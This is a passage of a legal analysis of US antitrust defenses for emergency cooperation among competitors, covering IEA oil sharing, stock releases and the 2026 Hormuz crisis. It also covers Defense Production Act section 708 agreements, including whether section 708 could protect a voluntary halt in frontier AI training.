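Congress extended the defense to coordinated stock releases in 1998, but in January 2025 the *Purpose and scope* section of those rules in the Code of Federal Regulations still referred only to the treaty's provisions on information and allocation. A plaintiff might therefore argue that companies helping with a stock release were acting outside the rules. The argument looks weak, because the Justice Department amended the Voluntary Agreement to cover stock releases, and companies follow the agreement's procedures on data and meetings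 during stock releases too. But the defense requires compliance with the rules, so it would help companies if the department updated them.

### What changes in a declared emergency

Once the President declares an international energy supply emergency, the Energy Department notifies the participants, who then have much more freedom under the agreement. The table compares the agreement's main provisions.

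| Subject | Ordinary times | Declared emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of meetings | 14 days, unless the Energy Department accepts less | A telephone call is enough if time is short, with written details as soon as practicable |
| Confidential data | Only types that officials have approved in writing, normally in combined form | Also any types that companies reasonably need to carry out the agreement and approved plans |
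| Joint action | Planning, tests and help with coordinated stock releases | Also sharing transport and storage, and changing production, to carry out allocation |
| New plans of action | Officials must approve them | They count as approved if neither the Energy Department nor the Attorney General objects within 20 days |
| Leaving the agreement | 30 days' notice | The Energy Department can postpone the departure by up to 60 days |

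Companies still have to tell the Energy Department, the Attorney General and the FTC what types of data they are exchanging. The Energy Department can set conditions for further exchanges, but by then competitors may already have seen the most sensitive figures. Once the Industry Supply Advisory Group (ISAG) has convened, it can remain in continuous session without giving notice of each meeting.

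To carry out allocation, participants can pool tankers, pipelines and storage regardless of who owns them. They can also agree to raise or lower oil production, switch refining equipment between products, process each other's crude oil or exchange refinery capacity. Outside an emergency, courts treat an agreement between rivals to produce less much like price fixing, because scarcity raises prices. In 1998 the Justice Department described its role in drafting that year's amendments to the Energy Department as making sure companies could not use the agreement to collude on prices. The production clause doesn't let companies set a price, but cutting output can still raise prices. The main protection for the public is that any cut has to serve the IEA's allocation program and stay within the agreement and approved plans.

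#### Reporting joint action

Companies that act together, or agree to do so, must report it to the Energy Department and the Attorney General within 72 hours after the end of the week in which they acted or agreed. An approved plan can set different reporting rules, and the Energy Department can allow more time. The report must explain how the action carries out an approved plan, list the companies that took part, state how much oil was involved and name someone who can answer questions. Companies also keep separate records of their meetings and calls.

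Suppose two companies agree on a cargo exchange on a Monday morning. The week ends on Sunday night, and their report is due by the following Wednesday night, more than nine days after the deal. The tanker may have unloaded by then. If officials decide that no approved plan covered the exchange, they can disapprove it. The companies can still use the antitrust defense for what they did before they heard of the disapproval, as they can when a plan is revoked.

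#### Approval by silence

The 20-day rule for new plans prevents a slow official from delaying emergency deliveries, but a plaintiff could argue that an official's silence is not the approval that section 252 requires. The companies could answer that the Attorney General accepted this procedure in advance by approving the Voluntary Agreement. A careful company would still ask for written approval before moving any oil.

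After the President finds that the emergency is over, participants can't start new joint action under these emergency powers. They have up to 90 days to finish what they have begun, which gives a tanker time to complete its voyage. The Energy Department can extend that period with the Attorney General's agreement.

### The Second Plan of Action

The emergency clauses describe joint action in broad terms. In 1988 the Attorney General added the Second Plan of Action, an appendix to the Voluntary Agreement that describes what US companies may do while the IEA is allocating oil. It appears to be the plan that GAO described that year, which protected only Type 2 transactions.

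In a Type 2 transaction, as Scott describes it, the IEA first calculates each country's share, and a company then makes a "voluntary offer" to move a cargo from a country with too much oil to one with too little. ISAG experts help develop the offer and advise on whether it is acceptable, and the IEA approves or rejects it. If the offer is approved, the company carries it out while the ISAG monitors the delivery.

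Suppose Italy is owed 2 million barrels for the month and the Netherlands has to give up the same amount. A company offers to send a cargo of 700,000 barrels to Genoa instead of Rotterdam. If the IEA accepts, Italy is still owed 1.3 million barrels, the Netherlands still has to give up 1.3 million, and the experts look for more offers. Governments can order deliveries to fill any remaining gap.

In a Type 1 transaction, a company uses the IEA's figures to redirect oil through its own trading, without submitting an offer. Scott wrote in 1994 that these transactions were growing in importance, so the plan seems to have left a growing part of the system unprotected. The gap matters less if a company acts alone, because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A company that sees Italy is short and sends its own tanker there needs no antitrust defense unless it arranges the move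 with a rival.

The IEA has used exercises to keep these procedures working. In November 1998 it trained the ISAG and then simulated a disruption that grew in three stages until it passed the 7 percent threshold for allocation. Bamberger reports that better communications and offer procedures let participants match offers faster than in earlier tests. Some companies and governments thought the shorter exercise had not adequately tested important parts of the system. Neither they nor the IEA was eager for another full test, partly because budgets were tight.

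### Records, withdrawal and expulsion

Participants must keep, for five years, full records of everything they do under the agreement, including internal company documents about any meeting or joint action. The Energy Department, the Attorney General and the FTC can demand these records in writing. Unlike the official transcript of a meeting, internal documents can show what a company did with the information afterward.

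A company that wants to leave must first meet its existing obligations. The Energy Department can expel a company from the agreement or from a single plan with ten days' written notice, after consulting the Attorney General, the FTC and the State Department. The agreement lists failure to correct a disapproved action as one reason for expulsion but doesn't limit the department to that reason. An expelled company would lose the agreement's antitrust protection for future cooperation, while its competitors would keep theirs.

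The agreement has no end date. Unless the Attorney General revokes it, it is in effect whenever section 252 or another law authorizes it, so it can resume after a lapse in that authorization without every company having to sign again. One lapse lasted from September 1997 until June 1998, according to Bamberger, far longer than those in the early 1980s.

### The companies also needed protection in Europe

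Section 252 does not protect companies in Europe, where many of the diverted cargoes would land. Article 85 of the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, prohibited agreements between companies that restricted competition and affected trade between member states. Scott reports that company representatives delayed some of their early IEA work while officials in Washington and Brussels dealt with the legal risks.

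The first European answer came in 1976, when Schlieder, the head of the European Commission's competition department, wrote in a letter that the companies' planned work with the IEA was not in itself incompatible with the competition rules, provided they met certain conditions. By the early 1980s it seemed that the letter might not fully protect companies if a member state or a private party took them to court, a weakness it shared with the Justice Department's letter in *Hunt v. Mobil*.

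Some companies then applied for a formal exemption. Article 85(3) allowed the European Commission to exempt an agreement that improved the production or distribution of goods and gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as it restricted competition no more than necessary and did not eliminate it. The Commission ruled on the IEA's oil-sharing system in *Commission Decision Concerning a Proceeding under Article 85 of the EEC Treaty* (1983), published in the Community's Official Journal. Scott dates the decision to December 12, 1983, and writes that it exempted the companies for ten years, subject to conditions. On February 21, 1994, the Commission extended the exemption for another ten years, and the Official Journal published that decision on March 11.

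This was an exemption rather than a defense, but a company sued in Europe would still have had to show that its actions fell within the decision and met its conditions. Like the US government, the Community sent monitors to IAB meetings.

The exemption dealt with oil sharing, but by the 1990s governments preferred to release stocks. After the United States extended its defense in 1998, the IEA asked the Commission whether the exemption also covered companies that helped with coordinated stock releases. A Commission official confirmed in a letter on October 7, 1998 that it did, and noted that the formal exemptions had replaced Schlieder's letter. So for stock releases the companies again relied partly on a letter, although this one interpreted a formal decision.

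The 1994 extension would have expired around 2004. In May 2004, the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions. Companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the treaty's conditions, and a competition authority or court can later disagree. Unless the Commission has given them some other assurance, oil companies that work with the IEA may have less legal certainty in Europe today than they had in 1984.

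## The defense in real emergencies, from the 1990-91 Gulf crisis to the 2026 Hormuz crisis

Congress wrote section 252 for allocation, but governments have not used allocation in any oil emergency since 1975. Since the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, they have usually coordinated stock releases instead. US companies had no antitrust defense for helping with those releases until 1998.

### The Iranian shortage and the 1984 stock decision

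The mismatch first appeared in 1979, when the revolution in Iran cut off much of the country's oil. GAO (1993) described the loss as significant but too small to start allocation. IEA governments instead agreed to cut their demand on the world market by about 5 percent, but failed to do so.

As in 1973, some companies shared oil anyway. GAO obtained data from 19 US-based companies and found that six, all large multinationals, had each divided crude among their own affiliates at home and abroad in much the way the treaty prescribed. The United States lost some crude oil as a result. These companies had little need for an antitrust defense for this, because they were not making agreements with rivals.

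The shortage exposed a gap in the treaty, because a loss below the 7 percent needed to start allocation could still do serious economic damage. In the early 1980s the US government wanted to leave small disruptions largely to the market and improvise if necessary. The IEA wanted a plan, and many US oil industry officials agreed. By March 1984 the US government had its own proposal for a major disruption, which was to sell oil early and in large amounts from its emergency stockpile, the Strategic Petroleum Reserve.

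The IEA's governing board adopted a policy along these lines on July 11, 1984, after the United States pressed for it. According to the Department of Energy, the members had concluded that a prompt joint release could quickly replace lost oil in most disruptions and limit the economic damage. The decision has no 7 percent threshold, so members can act whenever they judge that a disruption threatens severe economic harm. They can release stocks above their required 90-day reserve, restrain demand or switch to other fuels.

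In a stock release, companies buy, ship and refine the oil much as they would any other, so rivals have far less need to cooperate than under allocation. But the IEA still benefits from the companies' advice. A government that releases heavy crude, for example, needs to know whether nearby refineries can process it. Congress amended section 252 in 1985, a year after the IEA's decision, but did not extend the defense to such advice.

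### The Gulf crisis of 1990–91

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an embargo then stopped both countries' oil exports. The IEA calculated that the loss was too small to trigger allocation. Oil prices rose rapidly, but governments kept their emergency stocks in reserve for five months.

On January 11, 1991, with war approaching, the IEA's members activated a contingency plan to make 2.5 million barrels of oil a day available to the market. About 2 million would come from government and commercial stocks, according to GAO, and the rest from restraining demand and switching fuels. The United States drew down 17 million barrels from its reserve that month, about as much as the whole plan was meant to provide in a week.

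The IEA had prepared the plan without asking US companies for their views, which the Department of Energy attributes to the limits of section 252. The section did not forbid a company to give its opinion, but it offered no defense to companies that did so together. A single company writing to the IEA would have run little risk, but the IEA's industry groups work by bringing competitors together, and discussing a release in that setting was dangerous.

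The IEA lost a lot of expertise this way. At the start of the 1980s, 21 of the 47 oil companies in its industry group were American (GAO 1981). US companies could still supply data through the treaty's information system, which the defense already covered.

It is hard to tell whether the missing advice did any harm. IEA members considered their first joint response to a disruption a success, but there was no actual shortage of oil when they put the plan into effect, so it didn't test how well they could manage one without the American companies. GAO questioned the timing, asking whether a release soon after the invasion would have softened the economic effects of the first price rises, but it did not blame antitrust law for the delay.

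#### The companies' other condition

A legal defense was also not enough to make companies give up oil. In 1983, most of the major US companies GAO interviewed said they would not volunteer supplies unless the government made sure their domestic competitors shared the burden.

The government never set up such a program. Officials argued that the United States would probably receive oil under allocation rather than give it up, and that companies could buy replacement oil on the market or from the reserve. When GAO surveyed eight major refiners for its 1992 report on the Gulf crisis, four thought the country needed a burden-sharing program, three did not, and one had no opinion.

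The IEA's exercises could not show how companies would behave when real cargoes and customers were at stake. In the 1985 test, according to GAO, the US government required its companies to "volunteer" an enormous amount of oil, which made the IEA's task easier.

### The 1998 amendment

Congress finally extended the defense to stock releases and related government measures in Public Law 105-177, at the administration's request. (The Energy Department's notice on the change twice misprints the number as 105-77.)

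The companies' Voluntary Agreement then had to change too. Staff of the Energy, Justice and State Departments and the FTC worked out the amendments with the IEA's staff and lawyers for several oil companies. The Department of Energy wanted the amendments in force by the first week of September 1998, because the Industry Advisory Board (IAB) was due to meet on September 11 to discuss the design of a stock-release exercise that fall.

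The Justice Department approved them in a July 27 letter. It judged that the new text guarded well enough against price collusion for companies to start helping the IEA plan a release. Collusion is a realistic worry even when governments own the oil, because companies that learn the size and date of a release before the public does could agree to hold back their own sales until the market has absorbed the extra oil.

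The FTC had no objection, but its chairman pointed out in a letter of July 21 that the amendments did not describe in detail how US companies would deal with each other and with the IEA during a release. The FTC's staff expected companies and officials to work this out at industry meetings that fall and put the details into later amendments. The Justice Department also offered to help draft more amendments "as needed", but it is unclear whether anyone added the details.

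#### Why the missing details matter

Under the Voluntary Agreement, the defense covers only acts within sections 5 and 6. Section 5 covers meetings and data, and since 1998 it has applied to stock releases too. Section 6, still titled "Emergency Allocation", covers joint action such as pooling tankers, and companies can use it only in a declared emergency. Under the 1998 text, companies can discuss a stock release with each other, but they have little protection if they organize the deliveries together.

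Suppose the Energy Department offers crude oil from the reserve, and two Texas refiners are interested. At an approved meeting, they tell the IEA which grades of crude their refineries can process. The defense covers this if officials have approved the exchange of that type of data. That evening, the refiners agree that one will bid only for the low-sulfur oil and the other only for the high-sulfur oil. This is bid rigging, which the defense does not cover.

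If the refiners agreed only to share a tanker, they would have a better case. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and might well find that sharing the ship saved money without harming competition. But they would have to win on that ground, because the 1998 text does not describe tanker sharing as part of a stock release.

The amendments did make one of the emergency arrangements available for stock releases. When the IEA's governing board decides on a release, the industry's supply experts can meet in continuous session even if the President has not declared an emergency.

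IEA governments released stocks together again in 2005 after Hurricane Katrina, in 2011 during the war in Libya, and twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### The 2026 Hormuz crisis

In 2026 the war between Iran and the United States and Israel blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. On March 11 the IEA's 32 members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels of oil, the largest release in the agency's history.

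IEA members had released about 325 million barrels by October 7, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026). They still had about 1.1 billion barrels in public emergency stocks, including more than 200 million barrels of diesel. By October 15 the total released had reached about 330 million. The governing board then agreed to speed up the release of the remaining 100 million or so and to release more than 20 million barrels of diesel as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). The final total will exceed 400 million because some countries are releasing more than they promised in March.

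The October decision followed pressure from Washington. Diesel prices had reached records in many markets, and President Trump had warned that he might ban US diesel exports unless other countries released more diesel. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, then agreed on October 2 to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reported that analysts and some governments doubted that the full amount was new, since IEA members had yet to deliver about 100 million barrels they had already announced.

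In mid-November they still had 71 million barrels to release by the end of February 2027, about 600,000 barrels a day, according to Lenta.ru's *Мировые запасы нефти решили откупорить* (2026). The United States was to supply 37 million barrels of crude. Most of the rest was to come from Europe, mainly Germany and France, and included 15 million barrels of diesel. By then the market was recovering. The IEA expected supply to exceed demand in the last quarter of 2026, and observed stocks had risen by 52 million barrels in October, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

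The disruption was on the scale that allocation was designed for. From March to September, world oil supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier. The IEA's figures for October imply that the world had been producing about 108 million barrels a day in October 2025, so the loss was a little over 7 percent. This doesn't prove that the treaty's threshold was met, because the treaty measures the supply of IEA members rather than the world's. Governments chose to sell oil from their reserves even in a crisis of this size, which shows how firmly they now prefer stock releases.

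#### What US companies could not do

The IEA's decisions in March and October dealt with oil stocks, so they gave the President no basis for finding that the treaty required allocation. The President therefore probably did not declare an international energy supply emergency in 2026.

Without a declaration, US companies could advise the IEA on the stock release and exchange approved types of data, but they could not use any of the Voluntary Agreement's emergency powers, such as pooling ships or treating an official's silence as approval of a new plan.

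For example, two US companies might have had diesel at sea in October 2026, one cargo bound for Hamburg and the other for Marseille. If each port needed the fuel sooner than its ship could arrive, the companies could have saved a week by swapping destinations. An approved plan could have covered the swap in a declared emergency with the IEA running allocation, but in 2026 the companies would have had to rely on ordinary antitrust law. A single swap that got fuel to customers sooner would probably have been lawful. An agreement that one company would supply Germany and the other France for the rest of the winter would have divided the market, which is illegal per se. Most rerouting in a crisis probably raises neither issue, because companies do it alone.

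The companies also lacked the special defense against breach-of-contract claims. A seller whose cargo was stuck behind the Strait of Hormuz would have had to rely on its own contract, which might excuse a delivery that war had made impossible. The government also could not use section 251 to order companies to supply particular countries.

### What the meeting notices show

While governments released oil, the companies kept meeting with the IEA in Paris and online. The Department of Energy announced meetings for June 17 and 18, 2026, at which representatives of US companies on the IAB would join committees of government officials, but it did not name the companies.

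The committee on emergency questions met on the first day. Its agenda began with a session for "IEA Member Countries Only", which covered members' stock levels, the collective action (the stock release) and emergency data collection. The next session was open to "association countries", which work with the IEA without being full members, and included the shortage of liquefied petroleum gas, governments' responses to the crisis and an update from the IAB.

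Taken literally, the words "Member Countries Only" exclude companies. They may have been meant mainly to exclude the association countries, since the department described the notice as permitting companies to attend the meeting as a whole. If companies did have to wait outside, this had an antitrust benefit, because competitors did not hear governments discuss future releases before the news reached the market. But the companies also could not respond to what officials said about the release, although Congress had changed the law in 1998 so that they could advise on such matters. The same committee had scheduled a closed session in March 2025, before the crisis, on stock levels and changes to the IEA's own structure, so the later one was not a response to the crisis.

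On the second day the emergency committee met jointly with the committee on the oil market. The agenda included jet fuel, oil inventories, a traders' view of the market, the time needed to rebuild infrastructure in the Middle East, and "US Industry Response to Crisis". Whether the last item was sensitive depended on what the speaker presented. Competitors would learn nothing new from published figures on last month's drilling, but if a producer told them how much it planned to pump next year, they could use the information to keep output low.

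#### Late notices

Officials have often given less public notice than the seven days the Energy Department's rules generally require. The table shows four rounds of meetings, including the November 2025 round. The March 2026 dates come from PolicyRisk's *IEA Gears Up for Paris Meetings on Global Energy Crises* (2026), which summarizes the official notice.

| Meetings in Paris | Companies' online preparatory meeting | Notice published | Time before the first Paris meeting |
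|---|---|---|---|
| March 26–27, 2025 | March 20 | March 26 | Same day |
| November 19–20, 2025 | November 13 | November 13 | 6 days |
| March 25–26, 2026 | Date not given in the summary | March 23 | 2 days |
| June 17–18, 2026 | June 10 | June 8 | 9 days |

The March 2025 notice appeared six days after the companies held their preparatory meeting. The Department of Energy blamed "unavoidable logistical issues". In March 2026 the public got two days' notice of the meetings that followed the biggest stock release in history. The department met the seven-day standard for the Paris sessions in June but gave only two days' notice of the preparatory meeting.

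Late notice of an IEA meeting does less harm than late notice of a public hearing, because the IEA's groups can meet in private and the antitrust agencies can learn about a meeting in other ways. But a small refiner or a consumer group may depend on the Federal Register to find out that large oil companies are about to meet. If the notice appears on the day of the meeting, it is too late for them to raise concerns with the Justice Department first.

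A plaintiff might also argue in court that the companies lost their defense because a notice was late, even though an official made the mistake. Officials also rely heavily on old text for the notices. In the June 2026 notice, they still invited the "General Accounting Office", which was renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004.

### How well officials supervised the companies

The most detailed evidence on supervision comes from the IEA's first allocation test, in the fall of 1976. Seven oil company experts, and later nine, spent six weeks in Paris simulating the allocation of oil among countries. GAO examined the records and found that a federal employee had attended all 236 of the experts' formal meetings, some of which lasted only a minute.

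Much of the work took place outside those meetings. The experts recorded another 1,191 conversations with no official present, 711 of them face to face and 480 by telephone. They marked about 14 percent as possibly involving confidential data. The monitors praised the experts' conduct but could not know how many conversations went unrecorded.

The records also listed no one from the FTC or the Justice Department at more than a third of the formal meetings. Some may have attended, because note-takers did not always list every official. Officials from the Energy Department's predecessor or the State Department were present instead, which satisfied the rule that a federal employee must attend. But Congress had given the job of protecting competition to the FTC and the Justice Department. GAO recommended that Congress clarify who had to monitor what.

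The FTC had four people working on the program part time and gave them no special training for it. The head of its competition bureau thought antitrust experience and sound reasoning were enough. The bureau had not evaluated its own monitoring of the test and did not plan to.

The test was also much easier to supervise than an emergency would be. The experts used altered data that were almost a year and a half old, and they moved no real oil. When they asked for the actual 1975 figures to check their work, the monitors refused because of the risk to competition. In an emergency, a larger group would work with current data. The industry group concluded that the record-keeping rules would be unworkable under those conditions, and the government's antitrust monitors had doubts too. The experts wanted to stop recording routine conversations about procedure. Officials considered this but had trouble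 defining which ones were routine.

The FTC concluded that the companies' work during the period that included the test had probably not significantly harmed competition or small businesses. Because no real oil changed hands, this is weak evidence about the effects of such work in an emergency. The monitors thought that the experts might have gained a better understanding of the international oil market, and that exchanging current data in a real emergency could conceivably hurt competition.

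Over the next few years GAO heard complaints that supervision was too secretive and too slow. The government classified large parts of the transcripts of industry meetings regardless of their content and took a long time to release the rest, which made it harder for outsiders to check what the companies were doing. Some companies told GAO that US officials did not always clear them to attend meetings in time. Without clearance, US companies could not take part and the meetings could not go ahead.

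Foreign governments and oil companies also resented the reach of US antitrust law into an international agency. GAO's 1981 report found that antitrust concerns had increasingly interfered with US energy and foreign policy aims, and that it was still uncertain whether the safeguards prevented all harm to competition. But GAO judged the system, if strictly monitored, far better than leaving companies to allocate oil by themselves, and advised against fundamental changes.

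Officials at the White House and the State, Energy and Treasury Departments told GAO for its 1993 summary that, as far as they knew, the executive branch had never evaluated US participation in the IEA. GAO's own findings on the antitrust safeguards up to then came from planning meetings and exercises, and GAO made them at least five years before the defense was extended to stock releases.

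## The Defense Production Act route: a general power to approve agreements between competitors

Only oil businesses can use section 252, but section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 is open to competitors in any industry if the federal government asks them to cooperate for national defense. The FTC gives the example of shipping companies that agree to make their vessels available to the military in an emergency. Oil companies used an earlier version of section 708 in 1975 for their first agreement to help the IEA. Because section 708 isn't limited to one industry, the government might be able to use it for an AI training halt without a new law.

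### How oil companies came and went, 1975–76

Section 708 originally let the President exempt companies from antitrust law for any "act or omission to act" that he had requested under a voluntary agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). The statute left most safeguards to the Attorney General and the agency sponsoring the agreement. The oil companies that joined the temporary agreement of April 1975 relied on this exemption.

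By December, two bills in Congress were about to change the arrangement. One rewrote section 708, replaced the exemption with a defense, and added a section 708A with separate procedures for the IEA program. The other, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, contained section 252. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1975* (1975), which reproduces the file on the first bill, shows that much of the administration did not want the new procedures but also did not want the delay that fighting them would cause.

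The Justice Department told the White House budget office that nobody had shown a need to write the safeguards into law, since they largely repeated what the department already required. It also disliked a new test of "good faith", which would give the parties something else to argue about in court. The Defense Department worried that requiring the President to first find a direct threat to national defense would rule out orderly planning before a threat appeared. The FTC, which gained a bigger role, supported the safeguards.

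Nobody recommended a veto, partly because the whole Defense Production Act had expired on November 30. The Federal Energy Administration, a predecessor of the Energy Department, warned that even a short lapse could raise doubts about the oil companies' protection. Congress passed a second bill to make the renewal retroactive, and both bills became law on December 16.

The energy agency explained that section 708A allowed for the "peculiar character" of the groups the IEA had set up. Section 252 contained similar allowances and soon made section 708A redundant. Congress enacted section 252 on December 22, 1975, and the section's procedures became compulsory 90 days later, on March 21, 1976. The new procedures for sections 708 and 708A were not due to start until mid-April, so they probably never governed the oil agreement. Congress repealed section 708A in 1991.

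Oil companies can't go back to section 708 for their IEA work. Subsection (a) of section 252, as printed in the U.S. Code, makes that section's requirements the "sole procedures" for agreements that carry out the IEA's emergency measures and for antitrust protection of those agreements. Subsection (h) makes section 708 inapplicable to the program. Otherwise, a company that broke a rule under section 252 might have tried to defend itself under section 708.

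The Federal Energy Administration warned that the two bills together would prevent voluntary agreements on international oil supply outside the IEA treaty, making it harder to respond flexibly to later disruptions. The Department of Justice noted in its 1982 memorandum that the energy act supported the treaty only as the United States had signed it in 1974, without later substantive amendments. The antitrust defense did not cover coordinated stock releases until 1998.

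### What the government has to do first

The current text of section 708, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires officials to take the first step. The main stages are:

1. The President finds that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or to preparedness programs.
2. A Senate-confirmed official, acting for the President, sponsors the agreement. The official must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the Attorney General's permission to approach them.
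3. Companies and officials draft the agreement at meetings that the sponsor chairs and the Justice Department and FTC attend. The sponsor gives seven days' public notice and has someone make a word-for-word transcript.
4. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary for national defense and sends Congress a copy.
5. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, finds that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved by a less anticompetitive agreement or by no agreement at all. The finding appears in the Federal Register.

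Plans of action need the same certification and finding. The sponsor must also have rules for developing and carrying out agreements. If an event has damaged or destroyed critical infrastructure, the President can personally excuse the sponsor from the ten-day consultation and allow some public notices to come later, but the Attorney General must still make the finding.

An agreement expires after five years unless the sponsor and the Attorney General repeat the certification and the finding. Until 2009 the limit was two years. Either official can change or end an agreement at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC. The companies lose their protection for anything they do afterward.

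A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out the agreement. The public can attend too, unless the sponsor closes the meeting on a ground in federal open-meetings law, such as protecting classified information or trade secrets. Participants have to be "reasonably representative" of their industry or the relevant part of it.

Presidents have interpreted the first requirement broadly. The Defense Production Act's definition of national defense covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). In August 2025, the Energy Department issued rules for agreements among domestic nuclear energy companies (Code of Federal Regulations, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act*, 2025). On June 11, 2026,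 President Trump used the statute's own words to make the finding in a memorandum to the Defense Secretary about munitions (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*).

### What participants get in return

As under section 252, a company that is sued or prosecuted must raise the defense and prove it. It must show that it was helping to develop an agreement "initiated by the President", or carrying out an approved one, and that it followed the statute, the rules and the agreement. If it was carrying out an agreement, it must also show that its action was specified in an approved document or within the document's scope.

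The defense fails if the opponent shows that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". The statute puts the burden of proving this purpose on the opponent, although the Congressional Research Service says the company must show that it had no such purpose.

Section 708 also makes the defense available only if the President or the sponsor has "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement. If the sponsoring agency lost its staff and nobody read the companies' reports for a year, the companies might have no defense for that year, even if they had followed every rule.

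The defense also probably doesn't cover claims under state consumer protection laws, which generally forbid fraud and unfair business practices. It applies to federal antitrust law and to "any similar law of any State", but section 708 leaves unfair or deceptive practices out of its definition of the antitrust laws. Some commentators argue that consumer claims are nonetheless "similar" enough to antitrust claims for the defense to apply. The Congressional Research Service notes that plaintiffs can bring both kinds of claim over the same conduct, as they did against generic drug makers accused of fixing prices.

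A separate defense covers breach of contract when the main cause of the breach was action taken under an approved agreement during an emergency. The company must still do what it can to limit the other side's losses. The oil companies' version of this defense requires a presidential finding about the IEA treaty, while section 708 refers only to "an emergency" and doesn't define the term.

### Medical supplies in the COVID-19 pandemic

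On March 27, 2020, when hospitals were short of equipment, President Trump issued an order authorizing officials to use section 708 for medical supplies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published a draft agreement on May 19, after consulting the health department, the Attorney General and the FTC, and held a public meeting two days later. FEMA's head, Peter Gaynor, told the meeting that the agency wanted to let companies discuss bottlenecks, poor distribution and new sources of supply. He also thought the antitrust defense might ease their worries about being sued for cooperating.

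The draft set up a committee under a senior FEMA official, with members from the health department, the Justice Department and other agencies. Companies could take part if they had substantial resources or expertise in producing medical supplies. FEMA could also invite outside experts. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee's work would include:

- sharing information about manufacturing, supply chains and future demand;
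- deciding which supplies were critical and which needs came first;
- cooperating to make, allocate and distribute them.

FEMA could add other activities that it considered necessary to meet the pandemic's threat to national defense.

Suppose two mask makers both sell to hospitals in New York and Chicago, and one has a factory near New York while the other has one near Chicago. At the committee, with FEMA's approval, they could agree to supply only the city nearer their own factory for a month, which would save days of trucking. If they made the same deal on their own, it would look like an ordinary agreement to divide customers, which is illegal per se.

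The draft limited the defense to acts that FEMA's chairperson or another designated official oversaw and approved. A company had no protection for what it did before joining or after leaving. FEMA's general rules for these agreements also require the sponsor to call every meeting of participants or approve it in advance.

The agreement took effect in August 2020, nearly five months after the President's order. Its first plan of action, for protective equipment such as masks and gowns, followed in December. That is slow for an emergency, though much of the procedure exists to let outsiders object before competitors divide up the work. Under the five-year limit, the agreement would have ended in August 2025 unless officials renewed it.

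How much the agreement helped is hard to judge. The Congressional Research Service describes FEMA's agreements with medical suppliers and distributors as a way to coordinate information-sharing, and says some of FEMA's uses of the act during the pandemic were novel. Some members of Congress doubted that FEMA could manage these powers or coordinate other agencies' use of them. FEMA said it may have lacked enough trained staff, which may have added to the confusion among agencies. These criticisms concern everything FEMA did under the act, including its contracts and its action against hoarding, so they are little help in judging whether this agreement got more masks to hospitals. But an agency with too few trained staff may struggle to meet the requirement of active supervision.

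### Section 708 is permanent, but the rest of the act is not

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. In December 2025 Congress extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

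The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of the next stopgap funding law (2026) included another extension of the act. Smith reported in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026) that the law extended several other programs to December 11, 2026, so that is probably the act's new deadline too. A House bill would extend the act to 2031. The responsible House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill.

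Section 708 does not depend on any of these deadlines because Congress exempted it, along with a few other sections, from the expiry date. Accordingly, the U.S. Code includes a notice of termination under sections 706 and 709 but not under section 708.

A lapse could still create legal risk, because the definition of "national defense" is in another section, which does expire. If the President sponsored an agreement during a lapse, a plaintiff might argue that "national defense" had only its ordinary military meaning. A court might well reject that argument, because Congress is unlikely to have intended to keep section 708 in force while making it useless for most emergencies. Companies would be safer if officials acted while the whole act was in force.

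### Could it cover an AI training halt?

Suppose three frontier developers are willing to stop training more capable models for six months, and the President wants them to. Section 708 has never been used for a halt of this kind, so its wording and past uses are the only guide to whether it could protect the developers.

#### The threat to national defense

The President would need to find that conditions "may pose a direct threat" to national defense. If officials had evidence that the next models could help attackers shut down power grids, the finding would be fairly easy to support, because the definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. A fear that AI might one day escape human control would be harder to fit, because "may" allows for uncertainty but "direct" suggests a closer and more specific threat. Fears about mass unemployment would be the hardest to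 fit.

Courts are usually reluctant to second-guess a President on national security, so the bigger obstacle is likely to be political. A President who believed a halt would let China overtake the United States would see the halt as a threat and would not make the finding.

#### An agreement to produce less

Governments have mostly used section 708 to get more of something, such as ships, masks or munitions, whereas a training halt would restrict output. Before 2009, that might have ruled out approval, because agreements had to serve national defense through preparedness programs and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". Congress then deleted that phrase, and nothing in the current text requires companies to produce more. An agreement now only has to "help provide for the national defense".

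A plaintiff could still argue that section 708 is a law about increasing supply, because its heading still mentions expanding production and the Energy Department copied much of the deleted wording into its 2025 rules for nuclear companies. The Supreme Court has also required agencies to have clear authority from Congress before they settle questions of great economic importance, and stopping the development of the most advanced AI could be such a question. The developers could reply that the government would be approving a voluntary agreement, which is what section 708 allows.

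The defense's wording also poses a narrower problem, though probably a less serious one than it seems. Until 1991 the defense covered any "act or omission to act". It now covers "any action taken", and a company that halts training is refraining from action. But section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids the agreement, and signing an agreement is an action. Another part of section 708 still ends protection for any "act or omission" after officials terminate an agreement, which makes sense only if omissions were protected before. FEMA's draft agreement also promised the defense for omissions. The developers' lawyers would still want the agreement to describe the halt as a set of steps, such as shutting down a training run and reporting the shutdown.

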